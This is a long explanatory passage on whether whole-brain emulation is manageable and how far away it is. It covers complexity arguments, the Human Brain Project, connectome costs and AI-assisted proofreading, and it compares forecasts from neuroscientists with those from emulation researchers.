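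## Why large brain models and theories are hard to manage

When a brain model fails a test, its builders have to work out which part is wrong. A detailed model of a human brain would have trillions of parts, and the theory behind it would draw on findings from thousands of specialists. Some critics think nobody could keep track of all this. Versions of this argument go back to the 1940s, before anyone had mapped a brain.

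### A description as complex as the brain

The mathematician John von Neumann raised the problem in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a 1948 lecture. He started from Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's proof that a network of very simple model neurons can produce any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. Anyone who thought that no mechanism could do what a brain does would therefore have to point to behaviour that nobody could describe in this way.

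Von Neumann thought people could describe any single piece of behaviour, but he was less sure about behaviour as a whole. It is easy to explain how to recognise a triangle with straight sides. The explanation gets longer if it must also cover triangles that have curved sides, have gaps, or are shown only by shading. Yet recognising triangles is a tiny part of seeing that two things look alike. He suggested that the simplest full account of that ability might be the wiring diagram of the visual brain.

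Mathematicians later made this idea precise. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Since there are far fewer short programs than long strings, fewer than 1 in 500 strings of bits can be described by a program at least ten bits shorter. A brain isn't a random string, so a shorter description of it probably exists. But no general method can determine how far a given string can be compressed, and failing for a long time to find a compact theory of vision doesn't show that none exists.

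This is a bigger problem for theorists than for emulators, because if the wiring diagram is the simplest description of vision, copying it is a sensible way to reproduce vision. Von Neumann still wanted a new logical theory of complex machines and doubted that engineers could get much further without one. They have since built far more complex machines, including artificial neural networks whose workings nobody fully understands.

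Von Neumann also noted in the lecture that a common way to find a fault in a machine depends on there being only one, a more troubling point for emulation. Engineers often test half of the machine, then half of the faulty half, and so on. Thirty steps are enough to find one bad part among a billion. A brain model full of estimated values probably has many faults, and some may cancel out. In the two-neuron circuit, a model with a = 0.4 and b = 0.2 predicts neuron 1's activity correctly even if the true values are 0.2 and 0.4. Correcting a alone halves the product ab and makes the prediction worse.

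### Bonini's paradox

Bonini's paradox is that a model of a complex system becomes harder to understand as it becomes more complete. A complete model may be as baffling as the system itself. The paradox is named after Charles Bonini, a professor at Stanford's business school who published a computer simulation of a company in 1963.

Miłkowski (2015) concludes in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations* that modellers should simplify even if they have unlimited computing power. They should first choose what to explain, then include only what makes a difference to it. For example, an explanation of how a car moves should leave out a hat on the back seat.

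His example of a well-chosen model is Spaun, which Chris Eliasmith's laboratory published in 2012. It has 2.5 million simple spiking neurons, takes images of handwritten digits as input and controls a simulated arm. It performs eight tasks, such as copying a digit or repeating a list from memory. Its main purpose is to explain how a brain switches between tasks without rewiring. Its hypothesis about how the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, do the switching is specific enough that researchers can say what evidence would count against it.

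Even a perfect simulation of a brain might not explain how the brain works. The New Atlantis points out that Newton would not necessarily have discovered his laws by accurately simulating a falling apple. A simulated brain would be easier to study than a real one, since experimenters could pause it, record every neuron and repeat any experiment from the same starting state. But Jonas and Kording had the same kind of access to their simulated microprocessor, and the standard methods of neuroscience still failed to reveal how it worked.

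Bonini's paradox is a strong objection to building a huge model to understand the brain. But someone who only wants an emulation to behave as the original did can accept a model that nobody understands, as long as it works. If it fails, the builders face von Neumann's problem of finding many faults at once.

### Koch's calculation

In *Modular Biological Complexity*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch (2012), of the Allen Institute for Brain Science, responded to predictions that computers would fully simulate a human brain within a decade. He tried to quantify how hard it is to understand a living system completely, arguing that researchers would have to probe a large fraction of the interactions between its parts. Physicists can study one pair of gas molecules and apply the result to the rest because the molecules are all alike, but genes, proteins and cells differ too much for that.

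Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* explains his arithmetic. Koch used the Bell number, B_n, which is the number of ways to divide n different things into groups. Three things can form one group of three, three separate groups, or a pair and a single in three different ways, so B_3 is 5. Starting from B_0 = 1, each Bell number follows from the earlier ones:

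B_(n+1) = Σ_k C(n, k) B_k

Here k runs from 0 to n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For 10 things, B_10 is 115,975. The sending side of a synapse contains about 1,000 proteins, and B_1000 is about 10^1927.

Koch then estimated that working through the interactions among the 2 million neurons of the visual cortex would take on the order of 10 million years, even if the speed of investigation kept rising in line with Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer power. Faster computers hardly help, because the Bell number for 2 million has over 9 million digits. Reaching it takes about 32 million doublings of speed, and each extra neuron adds about 17 more.

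The calculation assumes that any group of neurons might behave in a way that nobody could predict from smaller groups. This assumption matters much more than the choice of the Bell number, which counts the ways to divide up the whole set and so exceeds the number of possible groups. Ten things, for example, form only 1,013 groups of two or more. But 2 million neurons still form about 2^2,000,000 groups, which would take 2 million doublings. They form only about 2 trillion pairs, and if each neuron connected to 5,000 others, there would be 10 billion connections to examine.

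Real neurons fall between these extremes. They affect each other mostly through specific connections, but neuromodulators and neighbouring synapses on a dendrite can change what a connection does. Shiu and colleagues' fly model used only direct connections and the same rule for every neuron, and most of its tested predictions were correct. That would be surprising if every combination of neurons had its own unpredictable effect.

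Koch also proposed a solution, based on how engineers design circuits. If parts form modules, researchers can study each module separately and then how the modules interact. Splitting ten parts into two modules of five reduces the count from 115,975 to 106 (52 for each module, plus 2 for the pair of modules). According to Scientific American, the brain's modules probably won't be easy to define and may change from moment to moment.

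His estimate also applies to understanding a brain completely, not to running a model of one. A simulation calculates each neuron's activity from its inputs, so the work grows roughly with the number of synapses, and nobody has to examine every group of neurons first.

### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves's "complexity brake" is about the pace of research. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected accelerating technology to produce a "singularity" by 2045, in which machines far outstrip human abilities. *Existential risk from AI* reproduces passages in which they argued that this would require a deep scientific understanding of cognition, and that such understanding does not advance at an accelerating pace, as computer chips do. Breakthroughs come irregularly, and a new one can force scientists to reconsider ideas they thought were settled. Each advance also requires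 more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories.

They did not think a scan would avoid the problem. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats their comparison with a bird, whose flight nobody could simulate from an anatomical diagram without also knowing how the parts work together.

A simple model helps to show what the brake depends on. Suppose researchers start with Q questions, and each answer raises k new ones on average. If k is below 1, the total they must answer is

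Q + kQ + k²Q + … = Q/(1 − k)

With 1,000 questions at the start, the total is 2,000 if k is 0.5 and 10,000 if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the work never ends. Allen and Greaves gave reasons to think k is high, but they didn't measure it. AI Impacts made a similar complaint, that their case was only qualitative.

The value of k also depends on the goal. Someone who wants to understand the brain completely has to pursue every new question, but someone building an emulation can ignore questions whose answers would not noticeably change the model's behaviour. It may take an experiment to find out which questions those are.

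### The Blue Brain and Human Brain Projects

The most expensive and most controversial attempt to manage this complexity began in 2005, when the neuroscientist Henry Markram launched the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland. According to Inference, he thought neuroscience had become hopelessly fragmented. In 2010 alone, researchers published more than 60,000 papers with the word "brain" in the title. Markram wanted to combine their findings in one detailed simulation.

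In 2009 Markram told an audience that it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union backed a larger effort, the Human Brain Project, with a planned budget of about a billion euros over ten years. Nautilus reports that scientists around the world were to book time on the simulated brain, and that Markram promised "computer-based drug trials" for psychiatric and neurological diseases.

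Blue Brain began by modelling a column of about 10,000 neurons from the cortex of a two-week-old rat, drawing on around 15,000 experiments. The modellers had no connectome, so they placed realistic neurons at random and assumed that connections form by chance where their branches meet. Miłkowski cites an estimate that this method gets about 74% of the pattern of connections right.

Many of the neurons' values came from published papers. Inference describes how researchers on the Human Brain Project converted printed graphs into equations, ran the model, and adjusted the numbers until its output matched the experiment. It warns that errors in single neurons would spread to the circuits built from them.

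In July 2014 about 800 neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the Human Brain Project. They objected to the removal of a neuroscience subproject and 18 laboratories, and wanted the project's funding to go to neuroscience more broadly if a formal review did not fix the problems. One signatory, the Nobel laureate Edvard Moser, told Nautilus that a simulation has to start from "some hypothesis about how it works".

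A mediation committee largely agreed with the critics in March 2015 and called for an overhaul of the project's scientific goals. It did not recommend closing the project, which also included work on databases, computing and theory. Peter Dayan, a committee member, called the simulation "scientifically misguided" but agreed with Markram that neuroscientists needed a better way to find out what was already known. He noted that their main annual conference had 30,000 posters. The project's leaders began to describe the simulation as a tool for organising data.

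Later that year, Markram and more than 80 colleagues published their reconstruction of a piece of rat cortex. It had about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses in roughly a third of a cubic millimetre. A human brain has almost 3 million times as many neurons. The simulated tissue reproduced several experimental results without further tuning, and it could switch sharply between synchronised and unsynchronised activity. The model left out glia, gap junctions, neuromodulators and learning.

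The detailed models did answer some specific questions. Electrodes in the cortex pick up slow voltage changes from many cells, which neuroscientists had traditionally attributed mainly to currents at synapses. A 2013 study with Blue Brain's models found that currents through the neurons' own active ion channels contribute more. It also predicted that spikes would heavily contaminate the signal at around 150 cycles a second, which Miłkowski says other work had already confirmed. He therefore regards Blue Brain less as an explanation than as an environment for building explanations. This part of the project had the kind of clear question he recommends.

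The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 without having simulated a human brain. It produced a shared digital platform called EBRAINS, detailed brain atlases, and personalised models that may help surgeons locate the source of a patient's epileptic seizures. These models are among the project's most practical results, and they omit most of the brain's detail by representing regions instead of individual neurons.

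The outcome discredits Markram's timetable and supports the view that collecting data without a research question is a poor way to understand the brain. It is weaker evidence against emulation as Sandberg and Bostrom describe it, because Blue Brain never tried to copy a particular brain from a scan. It combined data from many rats into a model of a typical piece of cortex and had to guess the wiring.

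### Simulations as large as a brain

Computers can now run models with as many neurons as a human brain. *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* (Wang and Aimone, 2024) describes one by Wenlian Lu and colleagues that ran on over 14,000 graphics chips. The table compares it with other large simulations.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Type of neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
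| IBM, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 9 trillion | about 5,600 | simple |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | about 6,000 | simple |
| Rat cortex, 2015 | 31,000 | 37 million | about 1,200 | many compartments |
| Lu and colleagues, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | about 560 | simple |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | about 2,900 | many compartments |

Neuron count is a poor guide to how closely a simulation resembles a brain. Reporters called IBM's 2009 model a "cat brain" because of its size. The New Atlantis replied that the researchers could have simplified the neurons further, simulated more of them, and called the result "human-scale" without making it any more meaningful.

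Lu and colleagues' model has the right number of neurons but gives them all the same simple design. Wang and Aimone say that it includes roughly a tenth of the brain's synapses, though the share is closer to a twentieth if the brain has a quadrillion synapses, as they estimate. The researchers fitted the model to brain scans of people who were resting or judging images. These scans measure changes in blood oxygen across whole regions, so they cannot show whether individual neurons behave correctly. Nobody has mapped all the connections between neurons in a human brain, so the model's detailed wiring could not have come from a real person.

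The 2025 model of the mouse cortex, by researchers in Japan and at the Allen Institute, has far more realistic neurons. It ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It still lacks learning and neuromodulators, and it leaves out the rest of the brain, which contains most of a mouse's neurons.

Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory and the links between chips now limit simulations of mammal-sized brains more than processing power does. IBM's model filled 144 terabytes of memory, or about 16 bytes for each synapse. At that rate, a human brain's quadrillion synapses would need 16,000 terabytes. No single chip can hold more than a tiny fraction of that data, so the model has to be split across thousands of chips.

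Splitting the model across machines can also leave processors waiting for data much of the time. When a neuron fires, the signal may have to reach thousands of others, many of them on different machines. For each one, a processor must fetch the synapse's strength from memory but does only a little arithmetic with it.

Lu and colleagues reduced the traffic by dividing the machines into groups. Machines in the same group exchange data directly, while a "bridge" forwards data between groups. If each of their system's about 3,500 machines sent data directly to every other, the system would need over 12 million one-way routes. Dividing them into 50 groups of 70, for example, would reduce that to about 244,000.

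More biological detail could make arithmetic the main limit again. Wang and Aimone think that adding learning and realistic dendrites may eventually make neurons require more computation to simulate than synapses. Researchers also want simulations to run much faster than real time, because learning and many brain diseases develop over weeks or months. The K computer took 40 minutes to simulate one second. At that speed, simulating a month would take about 200 years.

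In a 2019 talk, Idan Segev, who worked on Blue Brain, said its model of the mouse cortex had become too computationally demanding for the project's supercomputers. The team was considering replacing each detailed neuron model with an artificial neural network that imitates it. This would make the cortex model easier to run, but the networks' parameters would no longer correspond to particular ion channels, so it would be harder to predict the effects of a drug or a faulty channel.

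### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil answered Allen and Greaves later in October 2011. He argued that the brain's design must be much simpler than its wiring, because the design has to fit in the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, or 750 million bytes at two bits per pair. Much of this is repetitive, and Kurzweil estimated that it would compress to about 50 million bytes, about half of which concern the brain.

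Even at one byte each, a quadrillion synapses would need 40 million times as much information as the genome provides for the brain, so the genome can't specify them one by one. Most of the detail must come from general rules applied repeatedly as the brain grows, from chance, and from experience. Kurzweil's favourite example is the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons. He describes its design as one module of a few cell types, repeated billions of times with some random variation.

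Allen and Greaves had denied that the brain is repetitive in this way. In a passage Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they wrote that evolution had shaped every structure "to do a particular thing", and contrasted the brain with a computer's billions of identical transistors. Evidence from the fly supports both sides. Part of its visual system repeats the same circuit 721 times, but the male fly's nervous system as a whole has 11,710 types of neuron, with only about 14 neurons per type.

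Kurzweil is right that the brain's inherited design has limited complexity, but even a short set of instructions can be very hard to work out from the result. He himself compares the brain to the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate pattern produced by a short formula. Someone who had seen only the pattern could spend years looking for the formula. The genome doesn't give the design directly either, because it describes how to grow a brain and depends on living cells to carry out the instructions.

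His reply is also less useful for copying a particular person. The genome doesn't contain what that person has learned, so emulation would still require measuring the synapses that store it.

### Copying without understanding

Other supporters of emulation deny that anyone needs to find the brain's design. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) argues that people can scan and simulate systems they don't understand. He expected scanners to capture the brain's activity as well as its structure, and mentioned functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) as a sign of progress. fMRI was a poor example because it can't distinguish individual neurons or spikes.

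The economist Robin Hanson makes a stronger case in *The Age of Em*. He argues that brains evolved to process signals reliably, so the parts that carry them should be fairly well insulated from the cell's other processes. Engineers have already built artificial ears and eyes that rely on this separation. If researchers learn how each kind of brain cell transforms its inputs into outputs, they can connect models of the cells and reproduce the whole brain.

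Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, quotes Hanson at length and disagrees with him. Byrnes accepts that the first step is to map a human brain, but he thinks researchers must then work out what the brain's circuits are for, partly to find out what the scan missed. He would prefer an emulation made of learning algorithms that people understand, filled with data from one person's brain.

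One of his examples concerns the neurons that release the hormone oxytocin during breastfeeding. Every few minutes they fire together, and the pulse of oxytocin they release into the blood makes milk flow. Describing this behaviour was easy, but explaining it took about twenty years. Neither synapses nor gap junctions linked the cells. In a successful model published in 2008, they communicated through chemicals released from their dendrites, which textbooks usually treat as the receiving end of a neuron. A model with only the standard connections would not have produced the pulses, and its builder might not have known they were missing.

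Slow changes in neurons can also mislead experimenters. An animal that feels sick a few hours after trying a new food will avoid that food in future. Two molecular changes in certain neurons seem to make this possible. Both begin 15 to 30 minutes after the animal tastes the food, and one lasts about three hours and the other about eight. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds would find its responses inconsistent.

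Byrnes also questions whether cells are simpler to study than circuits, since there may be as many strange kinds of cell and synapse to characterise as there are circuits to understand. He estimates that the brain has at most a few thousand circuits and other functional components, because people have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which are also needed to build the rest of the body.

His examples show that Hanson's insulation is imperfect and that a standard list of neuron properties will miss some important ones, but not that researchers must understand the whole brain. Experimenters can compare a model cell with a real one over several hours, or stimulate one neuron and see whether its neighbours respond as predicted. Such tests can reveal a missing signal before anyone knows its purpose, as Randi and colleagues' experiments did with neuropeptides in the worm.

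But emulators can't tell how much a discrepancy matters just by finding it. If they know what a circuit does, they can tell whether an error is harmless. Otherwise, they may have to correct every error. The model of fly feeding was easier to judge because researchers already knew how a fly should respond to sugar. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation requires some functional understanding, so the dispute is about how much is needed. The evidence so far favours Byrnes for circuits with unusual chemistry and slow changes, and Hanson for fast circuits that run fairly directly from the senses to movement.

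### Whether AI loosens the brake

Much of the 2011 argument depends on the limits of human researchers, who need years to learn one specialism and cannot read 60,000 papers a year. AI systems can draw on many specialisms at once. Allen and Greaves thought the complexity brake would slow AI research too, and according to AI Impacts' summary, they thought it unlikely that anyone would create the equivalent of a brain from scratch by 2045. AI has advanced much faster than they expected, without a full theory of the brain.

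Recent results in mathematics are the clearest evidence that AI can do difficult theoretical work. During 2026, AI systems solved well-known open problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. If neuroscience mainly lacked people able to combine difficult ideas, AI could remove much of what slows the field down.

A theory of the brain may be elegant and consistent but false of real brains, and only measurements can show that. In mathematics, by contrast, a computer can often check an AI's proof without any experiments. AI has done well in neuroscience where a computer can score the answer. For instance, an AI that wrote programs to forecast zebrafish activity could test many designs against existing recordings. But searching through designs can't supply data from neurons that nobody recorded.

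AI might also make it possible to skip the theory. A commenter on Byrnes's post proposes filling a laboratory with cameras and sensors, recording a mouse in great detail, and training a network to make a virtual mouse behave the same way. This would avoid most of the problems of managing a detailed biological model. But the result would be a simulation, and it could fail in situations the recordings didn't cover.

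Developing theories faster would also move the bottleneck to later stages of research, such as testing and checking. If AI produces hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them, the untested ones will pile up.

A standard formula from computing shows how much this can matter. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

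1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a team spends half its time on theory and modelling and half on experiments. If AI makes the theory and modelling 100 times faster, the project goes only about twice as fast. It can't go more than twice as fast however much AI speeds up that work, because the experiments still take the same amount of time.

AI can help with the experiments too, by choosing the most informative ones and running the equipment. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory already identifies which neurons would be most useful to record, and Haspel and colleagues' proposed machine would test worms with little human labour. Mammals would be much harder to study, because theory can't remove the need to put instruments into a living brain. AI therefore seems likely to weaken the objection about manageability well before it overcomes the one about measurement.

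## How far away a whole-brain emulation is

Forecasts for the first emulation of a human brain range from the late 2040s to well into the next century. Part of this disagreement concerns projections from trends that researchers have tracked for decades, such as the cost of mapping a neuron and the number of neurons they can record at once. The rest concerns steps with no track record, especially inferring a neuron's function from its structure.

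### What a connectome costs

The first worm connectome, from 1986, cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, or about $5 million for the whole animal. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost in recent larval zebrafish projects at roughly $100 per neuron. That is a 165-fold drop in about four decades, or a halving roughly every five years. *The state of brain emulation report 2025 launched* attributes the drop to faster electron microscopes, automated tissue handling, and software that traces neurons through the images.

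At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain with 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and a human brain with 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. Both figures are probably too low at today's prices, because mammalian neurons are bigger and branch more. Schons reports that proofreading one fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, while a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. He estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron, or $70 billion for a mouse brain. Imaging also costs more per neuron. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the project's findings, a mouse has 500 times as many neurons as a fly but 10,000 times the brain volume, so there is about 20 times as much tissue to image per neuron.

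In 2023 Wellcome, a British research charity, published a more detailed estimate for a mouse. The table combines the figures Schons gives with a breakdown by E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit that develops cheaper ways to map brains.

| Stage | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging, with 20 electron microscopes | $200–300 million | 5 years |
| Aligning the images and tracing neurons | about $800 million | 2 years |
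| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | 7–15 years |

Proofreading makes up around nine-tenths of the total. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that it would take about 100,000 person-years. For 70 million neurons, that is less than three hours each, far below the 40 hours that Schons reports. Even the top of Wellcome's range may therefore require faster proofreading than people now manage on the largest neurons.

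### What automated proofreading has changed

Software may soon do away with much of the human proofreading needed to reconstruct neurons. In May 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, a program that proposes ways to join fragments of neurons and rejects those that would produce an implausible shape. It learned what neurons look like from thousands of reconstructions that people had checked. Schons says it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold.

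*AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) reports that training PATHFINDER partly on artificial neuron shapes cut its errors by 4.4%, which would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a mouse brain. If proofreading time falls in proportion to errors, the whole job would take about 3,600 person-years (157/0.044). Schons's figure for PATHFINDER's speed, 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour, gives nearly the same total for a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres. Wellcome's figures imply $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year, so proofreading a mouse brain would now cost roughly $250 million to $750 million instead of billions.

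Even if proofreading were free, imaging and tracing would still cost about $1.1 billion at the prices in the table, so a much cheaper mouse connectome would also require cheaper imaging. Schons expects imaging to get cheaper because expansion microscopy lets ordinary light microscopes do the job and E11 Bio's protein barcodes give each neuron its own colour code. He thinks these methods could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, suggest a figure nearer $30 million, or about 43 cents per neuron. They are arguing for such a project, and nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain by any method.

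Other tools have brought smaller savings or still make too many mistakes to work alone:

- *Autoproof* (2025) describes software that achieved 90% of the benefit of one proofreading task for 20% of the effort. On the male fly connectome it also joined fragments automatically, saving about four person-years. People still put in 44.
- Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026), in *ConnectomeBench2*, trained a model on a collection of over 700,000 decisions by expert proofreaders. It matched human accuracy on tissue from mice, humans, zebrafish and flies. On familiar kinds of tissue, its confidence was also a good guide to its accuracy, so people could check only the doubtful cases.
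- Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics*, tested general-purpose AI models on the same kind of decision. Without examples, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored between 57% and 73%, where guessing scores 50%. Smaller models with special training reached about 95% at spotting wrongly split neurons and 91% at spotting wrongly merged ones. When models had trained only on mouse and fly tissue, the best score for merged neurons in human tissue was 77%.

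FlyWire took about three million edits. At 95% accuracy, that many decisions would include 150,000 mistakes, and one bad merge can corrupt every circuit that the affected neuron belongs to. In September 2026 Januszewski and Jain wrote that even a fly connectome still requires years of human checking.

Schons multiplies his mouse figures by 1,000 to estimate that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions. This may be too low, since the volumes in *State of Brain Emulation 2025* make a human brain about 3,000 times the size of a mouse's. Mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require the cost per neuron to fall 10,000-fold, from $100 to about one cent. If the cost kept halving at its historical rate, that would take about 70 years. The same summary projects a much faster fall, to around $1 per neuron by 2030.

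### How fast recording is improving

Researchers can record up to a million mouse neurons at once, so recording all 70 million requires a 70-fold increase. If the number doubles every D years, the wait is

years = D × log₂(70) ≈ 6.1 D

The answer depends on which trend is used for D. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording reported that the number of neurons recorded at once had doubled about every 7.4 years. Zanichelli and colleagues instead estimate that data bandwidth, the number of neurons multiplied by the number of measurements per second, has risen about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling every 2.6 years. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* gives slower growth for data collection, about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. The table shows how long it would take to record every neuron if the number recorded at once grew at each of these rates.

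| Trend | Doubling time | All mouse neurons | All human neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron counts, to 2011 | 7.4 years | 45 years | 121 years |
| Data collection since the 1980s | 4.3 years | 26 years | 70 years |
| Data bandwidth since 2008 | 2.6 years | 16 years | 42 years |

The last two rows are optimistic because bandwidth can grow without any increase in the number of neurons. The largest mouse recording samples a million neurons about twice a second, which gives about 2 million measurements a second. Wang and colleagues' voltage recording of a zebrafish has almost twice that bandwidth with about a fiftieth of the neurons. It covers 19,039 neurons at 200.8 images a second, which gives 3.8 million measurements a second.

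Emulation would require measuring more neurons and measuring them more often. Measuring every mouse neuron 200 times a second would mean 14 billion measurements a second, about 3,700 times as many as in the zebrafish recording. Even if bandwidth kept doubling every 2.6 years, reaching that rate would take about 30 years, and reaching the equivalent rate for a human brain would take nearly 60.

None of these trends has to continue. Much of the recent growth came from imaging transparent fish and the upper layers of the mouse cortex, and the remaining neurons lie deeper, where heat, scattered light and damage from probes limit recording. A new method could also exceed the trend, as voltage imaging did when it went from recording hundreds of neurons to tens of thousands after 2008.

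If modellers can infer much of a mouse brain's activity from its structure and molecules, they won't have to wait 30 years for complete recordings before emulating it. Schons expects them to infer activity this way for any brain larger than a cubic millimetre. But researchers have barely begun to test the approach, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Thirty-three were specialists in how the brain stores memories, and the other 279 had taken part in COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. For the survey, an emulation had to behave indistinguishably from the animal it copied. The researchers asked for the years by which respondents were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that one would exist for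 at least one worm, mouse and human. These were the median answers:

| Animal | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The estimated dates for human emulation are especially rough because respondents chose from a fixed list of years, in which 2125 was the only option between 2095 and 2150. Only 12.1% of the memory specialists and 7.3% of the conference group responded, so the sample may not represent the field. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, though, so it shouldn't have attracted emulation enthusiasts in particular. Expertise in memory also doesn't make someone good at predicting the price of microscopes.

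The answers to two other questions help to explain the late dates. Respondents considered an emulation built from a map of one animal's brain and recordings from other members of its species. The median probability that it could in theory reproduce the mapped animal's long-term memories was 40%, rising to 62% if the recordings came from the same animal. Many neuroscientists therefore seem to think that structure alone may not be enough, and recordings from the individual are the hardest data to get for a large brain.

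Respondents were also divided on how likely it is that a well-preserved brain would keep enough information to decode at least some memories. Their estimates clustered around 10% and 75%, and relatively few were close to the median of 41%.

### What people working on emulation expect

Schons is far more optimistic. He thinks researchers could build an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval fish in three to eight years, given about $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He allows that costs could be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which would delay a human emulation to as late as the late 2090s.

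The Allen Institute also estimates that fly and zebrafish emulations are three to eight years away, and says a human emulation is probably a few decades away. These estimates add little independent support because they come from an article about the report that Schons led and an Allen Institute researcher co-wrote.

Schons and the survey respondents were partly forecasting different things. He expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals and to lack any one person's memories and personality, whereas the survey's definition requires an emulation to match the particular brain it copies. His dates also assume that the work gets funded. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* puts global funding for basic neuroscience at roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past two decades,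 so a $20 billion human project would use 40 years of funding at that rate.

But these differences don't explain everything. The median respondent gave a worm emulation a 50% chance by 2045, while Schons thinks a fly or fish emulation could be ready more than a decade earlier. Both forecasts could come true, since he chose those animals partly because a crawling worm is hard to record, but it is more likely that one of them is wrong.

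The date for a mouse emulation looks optimistic too. Wellcome's 2023 report set a goal of mapping the mouse connectome in 10 to 15 years, or by 2033 to 2038. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* cites an estimate of another 10 to 15 years. On either schedule, a mouse emulation in the 2030s would leave modellers at most a few years to work with the finished map, and forty years with the worm's map were not enough to emulate the worm.

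Eon, the company behind the virtual fly, has also named a mouse as its next target. Its fly relied on a connectome that other researchers had already finished, but no such map exists for a mouse.

The late-2040s date for a human emulation depends on several things going right in turn, which might include a successful small-animal emulation, a reliable way to infer function from structure, an affordable human connectome, and tens of billions of dollars in funding. If each of these four has a 70% chance of happening in time, given that the earlier ones have, the chance of all four is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. The 70% is only illustrative, but a forecaster can be fairly confident about every step and still expect the date to be missed.

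### Whether AI will arrive first

Even the earliest of these dates for a human emulation is about twenty years away. If AI keeps improving at the pace of the past few years, it will probably match people at most intellectual work well before then. AI systems would then help build the emulation, so forecasts that assume today's rate of research could give dates that are too late.

Schons expects AI to speed up some stages enormously but doubts that the whole process will speed up as much, because so much of it involves handling tissue. Chemicals take time to soak into a brain, even if AI plans the experiment. Testing is also slow, since checking whether a model learns as a mouse does over a month requires watching a mouse for a month.

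Mistakes would also be slow to correct. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that later discovers it needed another molecular label can't add the label and scan the same brain again. A careful team would test the full process on several mice, and perhaps on monkeys, before trying it on a person. AI could shorten the wait for a human emulation by decades and still leave years of laboratory work.

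### Results that would change the dates

The worm's wiring is already known, so almost all of the delay in emulating it comes from the difficulty of measuring what each neuron does. Haspel and colleagues' plan to make those measurements would be the most direct way to shorten the delay. If the measured functions correctly predicted how new worms respond to stimulation, an emulation could arrive well before 2045. If the predictions failed even with data from tens of thousands of worms, forecasts for every larger animal should move later.

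Testing is the bigger problem for the claim that a fly or a fish is three to eight years away. Jeffrey Brown, the MIT student who co-led *ConnectomeBench2*, says in the McGovern Institute's article that scientists don't agree on what would count as "good enough". Without a standard, somebody could announce a fly emulation in 2030 and start the same argument that Eon did. A stricter test is possible with the zebrafish whose activity and wiring have both been recorded. If a model of that fish predicted activity it had not been fitted to almost as well as the fish's own repeated responses do, that would support the early end of the range. The support would be stronger if the model also predicted the effects of switching neurons on and off in other fish.

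A poor result in the zebrafish would probably mean that models need more molecular detail. Schons mentions that an accurate model might require hundreds of molecular labels for each neuron. Microscopes can show only a few labels at a time, so researchers would have to stain and image the same tissue repeatedly, and connectomes would cost much more than current forecasts predict.

For the mouse, the main obstacle used to be the cost of proofreading the connectome and is now measuring how neurons function. A $100 million connectome would bring an emulation closer only if modellers also had a reliable rule for inferring how mouse neurons behave. Without one, the date would depend on progress in recording neural activity, and trends suggest that recording a mouse brain at 200 measurements a second won't be possible until the 2050s at the earliest.

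A human emulation faces the same obstacle on a far larger scale, and the manageability objection matters more here because errors are harder to find in a model with a quadrillion synapses. Copying a particular person also requires recovering their memories. If somebody reads a learned memory from a preserved mouse brain, the survey's median of 2125 will start to look too late. Evidence that memories depend on something that preservation destroys would be a serious setback, because no scan of a dead brain, however cheap, could then recover them.

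## Whether the objections apply to brain-inspired AI

AI has to wait for a brain emulation only if it depends on copying or understanding a brain. Several critics assumed that human-level AI requires an understanding of the brain, and argued that it must be a long way off because that understanding is.

### From a complex brain to distant AI

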